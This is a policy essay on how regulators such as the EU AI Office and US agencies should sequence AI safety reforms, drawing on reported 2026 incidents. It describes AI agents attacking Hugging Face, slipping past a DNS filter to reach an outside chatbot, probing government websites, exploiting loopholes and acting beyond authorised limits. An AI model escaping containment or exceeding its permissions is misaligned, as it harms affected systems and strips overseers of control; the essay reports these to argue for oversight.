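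The AI Office has some excuses for waiting. The detailed procedure for evaluating models and imposing fines took effect only on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The procedure covers technical access to a model, the choice of independent experts and a company's right to respond. Fines also carry political risk. After the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. A new regulator might also damage its authority more by losing an elaborate first case in court than by waiting.

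Still, the office could go further than asking questions without imposing a fine. It could ask a few experts from its scientific panel to examine one model closely under the new procedure. They are already thinking about loss of control, the subject of a special meeting the office convened for the panel on 9 October (European Commission). The office would probably learn more from this examination than from a third round of questions, and it would also find out how well the procedure works while little depended on the result.

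### The states and the Federal Trade Commission

Less is publicly known about American enforcement. Virkkunen said in November that several American states were investigating, but she didn't name the states or the laws they were using, so her remark isn't evidence that California has enforced SB 53.

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Under the law, a developer's loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in an evaluation designed to provoke it. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the attack met neither definition. The state also keeps incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027, so a regulator could receive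 a useful report without anyone else knowing.

An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The FTC polices companies that mislead consumers, so the inquiry may have made developers more careful with their public safety claims, but it doesn't show that any developer has changed how it trains or tests a model. Democrats have also signalled that they will examine AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents once they control Congress in January, according to Lau and colleagues, so the pressure to disclose will probably grow.

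### What the developers did themselves

OpenAI made its first changes within weeks. On 7 August, according to Reuters, it paused internal work on its Astra model that did not meet strengthened controls. On 18 August it announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It has since extended its monitoring and cut its frontier training off from the live internet.

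Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Six weeks after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, the two companies had interrupted training, testing and some internal use of their models. By comparison, Wells Fargo needed three years just to produce a plan that the Federal Reserve would accept.

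The comparison makes the developers look a little better than it should, because stopping work is the easiest kind of change. An executive can order a pause in one message. Rebuilding a training system so that it won't need another pause takes engineering work, and teaching staff to act on odd alerts takes even longer. Still, the pauses show that a frontier developer can tolerate interruptions to several kinds of work at once for a few weeks, at least while its main rival is doing much the same.

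The incidents explain these pauses better than European law does. OpenAI announced its training pause six days before the AI Office sent its first requests. The company was also changing its training runs and internal tests, and the Commission says the AI Act normally doesn't apply to those. Regulation may still have played some part, because the Commission gained its power to impose fines only 13 days after OpenAI discovered what its agents had done. Lawsuits and worried customers may have mattered too.

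| Change in 2026 | Most likely cause | Outside check | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic disables two models | Government pressure | Customers could see it | No, it was temporary |
| OpenAI's changes before releasing Sol | Government pressure | Presumably by US officials | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Anthropic tell the EU about incidents | Legal duty, at least partly | The Commission, which says its picture is incomplete | Partly |
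| Both companies pause some training or testing | Incidents | No full outside review | For a few weeks |
| OpenAI extends monitoring and isolates training | Incidents | No full outside review | Too early to say |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own choice, after tests | Mostly the company's own account | OpenAI has since produced a later model |
| Anthropic and OpenAI promise to host evaluators | Their own choice, under public pressure | Depends on the access they grant | Depends on delivery |

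### Did the changes hold?

OpenAI's new precautions had an early test on 20 September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a filter on DNS, the system that translates web names into addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's containment had failed again, two months after the Hugging Face attack. But this time OpenAI stopped the run, whereas in June its staff had received an alert and let the agents continue. If the company's account is right, it had become better at responding to containment failures but could not yet reliably prevent them.

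OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to the discovery that agents had probed US government websites over the summer. The difference matters to a regulator because a company that pauses on the day an agent escapes has good detection, while one that pauses over events from months earlier may have found them only by searching old records. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, but it decides for itself when that is.

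The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is perhaps the most impressive of OpenAI's moves. The company had planned to release the model in October, but Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in late September that it had shelved the release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI changed its plans because of this result, without an order from a regulator, at a time when it was earning tens of billions of dollars a year from its models.

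The Astra line continued after that decision, and in Gray Swan's tests the later GPT-6.2 Astra very rarely exploited loopholes. This is encouraging, but exploiting loopholes was only part of what went wrong with the earlier model. An agent could complete every test honestly and still log in to a system that nobody had asked it to touch. To find out whether OpenAI fixed the original fault, an independent tester would have to give the new model the same internal tests that the earlier one failed.

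Outside evaluators could do this if developers keep their promises. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed the company to hosting independent evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These matching commitments remove one common objection, that a developer that admits evaluators alone will lose ground to a more secretive rival.

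The value of the promise depends on details that the companies control. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research accepted terms that did not cover OpenAI's safeguards. Evaluators working under those terms could spend a year on site and still be unable to say whether the new containment works. They would be much more useful if they could choose which runs to inspect, attack the containment themselves and send their findings to a regulator without the company's approval. A developer might reasonably refuse to let them publish security flaws, but it has little reason to keep those flaws from the AI Office, which in November asked both companies how they had corrected their practices.

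## In what order should the reforms come?

A regulator should probably start with the measures that developers already know how to carry out, and phase in those whose effects nobody can predict yet. Phasing gives the regulator time to learn and to hire staff, but political support may fade before the later stages arrive. That support is strong in the United States now, but nobody knows whether voters will care as much in 2028. In an NBC exit poll from November 2026, cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates.

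### Big bang or gradual reform

Economists argued about a similar choice in the 1990s, when the formerly communist countries of Eastern Europe had to free prices, sell state companies and rewrite their commercial law. Some wanted a "big bang" that introduced every reform quickly, and others wanted to go step by step. Gérard Roland points out in *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies* that both camps were trying to make reform irreversible. Supporters of a big bang thought speed would make it hard for the next government to undo the reforms. Gradualists wanted each step to benefit groups that would then support the next one.

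Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, modelled a government that doesn't know whether its reforms will work or who will benefit from them. They found that a gradual package may be easier to start, since people can still turn back after the first step. The best order begins with reforms that win supporters for the rest. Gradual reform may also lead firms to invest more, because a firm that doubts whether a big package will survive has a good reason to delay investing, and less reason once a first step has worked. In an earlier version of the paper, they add that this investment can make the reforms harder to reverse.

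A frontier developer might put off building expensive monitoring if it expects Congress to repeal the law requiring it. Early reforms could also create supporters. Licensed verifiers would lobby for a law that brings them clients, and a developer that had already paid for safeguards would want its rivals to pay too.

The risk of reversal can be a reason to go slowly, although it is often given as a reason to hurry. Merlevede and Schoors (2005), in *On the speed of the economic reform*, simulated fast and slow reform using data from the transition countries. New reforms tended to reduce growth at first and raise it later, so a country that abandoned a large package early suffered the initial loss and gained little. Even a fairly small chance of reversal was enough to favour gradual reform. Fast reform is therefore better when support is likely to run out before the later stages, but not when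 the next government is likely to undo the reforms already made.

### A worked example

Suppose a full package of reforms is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the public. Adopting it all at once is then worth an average of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = +1.

The regulator could instead begin with a small first stage, which costs 1 and reveals whether the package is good. If the news is bad, reversing the first stage costs another 2. If the news is good, the legislature adopts the second stage with probability p, and the public gets the full 10. Staging is worth

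−1 − 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10p = 5p − 2.

Staging is better than acting at once, which is worth 1, only if the probability p that the second stage follows good news is above 0.6. If p is 1, staging is worth 3, because it avoids the loss of 8. If p is 0.5, staging is worth 0.5, which is better than doing nothing but worse than acting at once.

The example assumes that the first stage does no good by itself, that it reveals the truth perfectly, that delay does no harm beyond the 1 already counted, and that nobody can limit the damage from a bad package once it is in force. None of these assumptions quite holds for AI. A year of incident reports would be useful whatever came next, which favours staging. But the regulator would learn rather little from them about whether a power to block releases would work, and a year is a long time in this industry. Both points favour acting at once.

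The last assumption matters a good deal. If the regulator could withdraw a bad package early enough to lose only 4 instead of 8, making all the reforms at once would be worth 3, and staging could never do better. A regulator that corrects its mistakes quickly therefore has less need to stage its reforms. But the PCAOB took three years to replace its expensive standard on internal controls, so it would be unwise to count on quick correction.

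The result also depends on how likely the package is to work. The next table changes only that chance and keeps the other numbers.

| Chance that the package is good | Value of acting at once | Value of staging if the second stage is certain | Staging is the best choice if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −2.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 6.4 | 6.6 | 0.975 |

At 80%, the regulator gains almost nothing by waiting and should act now unless it is nearly sure that the second stage will follow. Requiring developers to extend their existing monitoring to internal tests is probably in this group. At 30%, acting at once does harm on average, and even staging is worthwhile only if the legislature is likely to complete the second stage. Requiring approval of a full safety case before every release could easily be in this second group while the science is so new. The numbers are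 invented, but the comparison is a reason not to put every measure on the same timetable.

### Lessons from Canadian sport

Some evidence on order comes from Canada's national sport organisations. Amis, Slack and Hinings (2004) followed 36 of them from 1984 to 1996 in *The pace, sequence, and linearity of radical change*. Volunteers had traditionally run these organisations. The federal government, which provided much of their money, pushed them to adopt formal plans and hand more of the work and decisions to paid professionals.

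Whether an organisation completed the transformation depended on changing a few "high-impact elements" early, above all who made the decisions, rather than on rapid change across the whole organisation. Organisations that wrote plans and hired professionals but still let the volunteers decide everything tended not to finish. Parts of the same organisation also changed at different speeds and sometimes went backwards.

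The Canadian study of sport organisations is some evidence against the view, supported by the study of minicomputer makers, that real transformation has to be fast and broad. It is also closer to regulation than the minicomputer study in one way, because the pressure came from a government. But sport organisations are small nonprofits, and a frontier developer doesn't depend on the government for most of its income. The organisations that gave professionals real power early may also have been the ones that already wanted to change.

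The nearest equivalent of a high-impact element at a frontier developer is the authority to stop a training run or block a release. If the Canadian result carries over, a regulator should settle who has that authority before it asks for better plans. This would be easy to order, but managers would also have to support the people who used the authority.

### What survives a change of politics

The case for acting at once depends on how long regulators keep their powers. Four recent examples are worth comparing, but all were chosen because something went wrong, so they can't show how often that happens.

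The chemical security programme, CFATS, lapsed in July 2023 when its legal authority expired. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, and the chemical industry's main trade group wanted it to continue. But one senator, Rand Paul, blocked a quick vote, and two years later Congress still had not revived the programme. A reformer can make repeal harder by creating groups with a stake in the reform, but their support may not help when the law expires unless legislators renew it. Some plants that had removed dangerous chemicals presumably never brought them back. AI developers' safeguards may be less durable, since an engineer can switch off a monitoring system in minutes.

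Congress gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau broad powers in 2010 and let it draw its money from the Federal Reserve, so that later Congresses could not easily cut off its funding. In February 2025 its new acting director, Russell Vought, told staff to stop nearly all work. That April he tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its 1,700 employees, though the courts delayed the dismissals, and in July Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half. The bureau's legal powers had hardly changed. An administration that controls who runs a regulator can often stop its work without repealing any law, and supervision is particularly vulnerable because it is largely discretionary.

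The PCAOB came closer to abolition. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have moved its work to the SEC. The Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in that type of bill, which needs only a simple majority, and senators dropped it. The high threshold for ordinary legislation, which also makes a new AI law hard to pass, protected the board from abolition, but the SEC then replaced most of its members and cut its budget.

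Europe's experience is the best test of staging, because the EU AI Act scheduled all its stages in advance. *Europe's Deregulatory Turn Puts the AI Act at Risk* (Lazaro Cabrera, 2025) traces the pressure against the Act to a report by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. The report, published a month after the Act became law, named it as a burden on technology companies. In July 2025 nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year pause on some duties, including those for general-purpose models. The Commission did not agree to a general delay then (Agence Europe, *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*). More than 50 civil society groups and experts urged it not to delay or reopen the law (ECNL, *Open letter against attempts to delay or reopen the AI Act*, 2025).

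Four months later the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The final law moved them from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Supporters of delay had a good practical argument, because most of the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, according to the Digital SME Alliance's *Joint Letter*. American nuclear plants had earlier run into trouble when a deadline arrived before a solution. But companies that never wanted the rules could also cite the missing standards, and it is hard to say how much each motive mattered.

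Despite the delay to the high-risk rules, enforcement against providers of general-purpose models began on time in August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the package that delayed those rules also added a ban, from December 2026, on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images. Even the groups pressing for delay distinguished between the stages. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, wanted more time on high-risk rules, yet Soares quotes it criticising Europe's "silence" after the Hugging Face attack.

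Two of these regulators received their main powers at once and two had staged programmes, but all ran into trouble. The details of the law seem to have mattered more than the pace of reform. An AI law would last better without an expiry date, with fees set outside the yearly budget, and with more than one authority able to enforce it. State attorneys general can still enforce much of federal consumer law when the bureau in Washington does not. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would remove some of that protection by overriding state laws on frontier safety. A Commerce Secretary who lost interest could then leave the main duties with nobody to enforce them.

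### Disclosure first or emergency powers first

Many proposals for AI begin with disclosure, then add audits, and finally give the government power to stop a model. Disclosure costs little and needs few officials. Auditors can use the disclosures to decide what to check, and audits supply the evidence a regulator would need to defend a stop order in court. California has roughly followed this order, first requiring disclosure and then adding voluntary audits, but it has not given the government power to stop a model.

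The main objection is that a catastrophe could happen during the first step. Some American lawmakers want an AI "kill switch" that would let the government suspend a dangerous model from the start. According to Lau and colleagues, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants incident reporting together with the power to halt catastrophically risky models. The FRONTIER Act also combines an emergency power with reporting duties and audits.

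Reporting duties and review by a judge within days should both begin at the same time as the emergency power. Officials can make little use of the power if they don't know there is an emergency. During the attack on Hugging Face, not even OpenAI knew that its agents were behind it, so no official could have ordered the company to stop them. Reporting duties would help with this lack of information. The power could also be misused, which review by a judge would help prevent. The export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models show that officials can intervene abruptly when they are alarmed and have no settled procedure.

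A regulator need not use its powers in the order the law grants them. The AI Office gained all of its main powers over model providers on the same day in August 2026, but it still begins with informal talks. Powers can affect companies before the regulator uses them. That month, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), from the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor, told providers to set up procedures for requests for information and model access, although the office had never formally demanded access to a model.

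Granting the powers together and using them in stages therefore avoids much of the dilemma. If the first requests reveal a serious problem, the regulator doesn't have to ask the legislature for another law, but it must be willing to go further. The open letter that Uuk summarises urges this, and Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission was already facing criticism in Europe over the pace and resources of enforcement. If a regulator never goes beyond asking questions, developers will reasonably conclude that they can ignore its other powers.

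### Which companies and risks come first

A small office also has to choose its targets. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI wants the AI Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, and she told Soares that it should not wait for a major incident. She suggested cyber risks as one possible starting point but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" had occurred. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed a letter calling for full use of the new powers, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia.

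Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Dagens PS that the Commission should resist the temptation to put all its supervisory resources into cybersecurity and loss of control. In her view, it should consider the full range of risks and should not choose what to enforce based on headlines.

The first months of enforcement give her some support. Borak reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (2026) that the office was expected to begin with issues common to all providers, such as safety and security. According to Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026), the first formal requests to leading laboratories asked how they test for cyber risks and what stops their models from taking unsanctioned actions. The choice was defensible because, although these subjects were in the news that summer, they were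 also areas where something had just gone badly wrong.

Other harms are less visible but may affect far more people. The Act's duties for the most advanced models cover harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as weapons and hacking. People who think an AI system has harmed them have few ways to make anyone look into it. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026), in *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them*, point out that anybody can complain under the Act, but the authorities don't have to investigate or even reply. A developer's own tests may miss discrimination that appears only after other companies build products on the model.

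The two priorities compete for staff less than they seem to, because they need different specialists. Testing an agent's containment takes security engineers, whom the AI Office struggles to hire. Work on discrimination or manipulation takes more lawyers and social scientists, whom it can recruit more easily. Other laws and authorities can also handle some of the work. In January 2026, for example, the Commission used the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, to investigate X over sexual images made with the chatbot Grok. No other body in Europe can use the AI Act to order OpenAI to let an inspector test its most advanced model, so it makes sense for the AI Office's few engineers to start with that kind of testing. Its legal staff could pursue the broader risks at the same time, which could leave both SaferAI and CDT reasonably satisfied.

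Competition for senior officials' attention is harder to avoid. A commissioner can publicly press only a few cases at once, and a model's dramatic escape will attract more interest than a pattern of biased answers. It would help to reserve a fixed share of each year's reviews for risks that have not been in the news, including biological risks and risks to fundamental rights.

### A possible schedule

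The schedule below is an inference from the staffing estimates and from what happened to earlier regulators. No government has adopted it. It assumes a new office with legal power over six frontier developers. The emergency power and review by a judge would both begin on the first day.

| Period | What the regulator would do |
|---|---|
| First 100 days | Require reports of incidents, including those in internal tests. Have each developer name people who can stop a run at any hour. Extend existing safeguards to internal tests. Ban retaliation against staff who report dangers. Visit each developer briefly and run an unannounced drill. |
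| Rest of the first year | Review testing, security, containment and monitoring, and internal use in depth at all six developers. Adopt the best current practice as an interim standard. |
| By the end of the third year | Make the interim standards that worked permanent and drop the others. Review the remaining practice areas. Repeat the early reviews on new models. Require approval in advance for a few especially dangerous uses. |

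The measures for the first 100 days are ones that developers already know how to take or that a lawyer can check. They also address the failures that mattered most in the Hugging Face incident. If the office opens with ten specialists, they would have about 110 working weeks between them in that period. Visits and drills, at eight staff-weeks per developer, would take 48 of those weeks, leaving the rest for hiring, writing the orders and handling problems.

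The office would have little staff time to spare in its first year. If it averaged 12 specialists over the year, it would have 480 staff-weeks. After the early visits, 24 in-depth reviews at 16 staff-weeks each would use another 384, leaving 48. That is enough to examine four new models at 12 staff-weeks each, but the developers might release 20. One serious incident, at 100 staff-weeks, would use up the remaining 48 and postpone at least three of the reviews. An office with six specialists would have to choose between covering all six developers and all four practice areas. It would probably learn more by reviewing containment and monitoring at all six, because it could then compare the developers.

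The AI Office has more people than this, but it has moved more slowly. By 10 November 2026, the end of its first 100 days of enforcement, it had sent two rounds of safety questions and announced no model evaluations. It may still lack some of the means to evaluate models. The European Commission plans to fund a new European capacity for this, which should arrive by 2027, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. The office could start short visits and drills before then if the developers agreed or it found a legal basis for them.

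Supporters of broad early action could fairly object that three years is too long. Developers may replace their main models several times in that period, and a regulator that began with containment might find that the worst danger lay in an area it had postponed. But the regulator could reorder the reviews at any time, since it would already have the powers. People who favour little regulation could object that even the first 100 days would bring orders from officials who had barely met the companies. This objection is stronger against new technical standards than against a rule that somebody must be able to stop a run.

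The third-year reforms are the least likely to happen, because an American office that opened in mid-2027 would reach them only after the presidential election of November 2028. Congress could improve the odds by writing the later duties into the original law with fixed starting dates, so that opponents would have to pass a new law to cancel them. Making the dates depend on whether the office was ready would be fairer to companies, but it would let an unfriendly administration postpone the duties indefinitely by refusing to hire. According to Lawfare, the Commission's original proposal for the high-risk rules combined both ideas by delaying the rules until standards were ready but setting a latest date. An AI law could do the same for advance approval, starting it once the office had decided a set number of trial cases on time, or by the end of the third year at the latest. If the office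 still wasn't ready by then, it would face a queue like the one at Britain's Building Safety Regulator, so the latest date should apply at first only to the few uses that most need approval.
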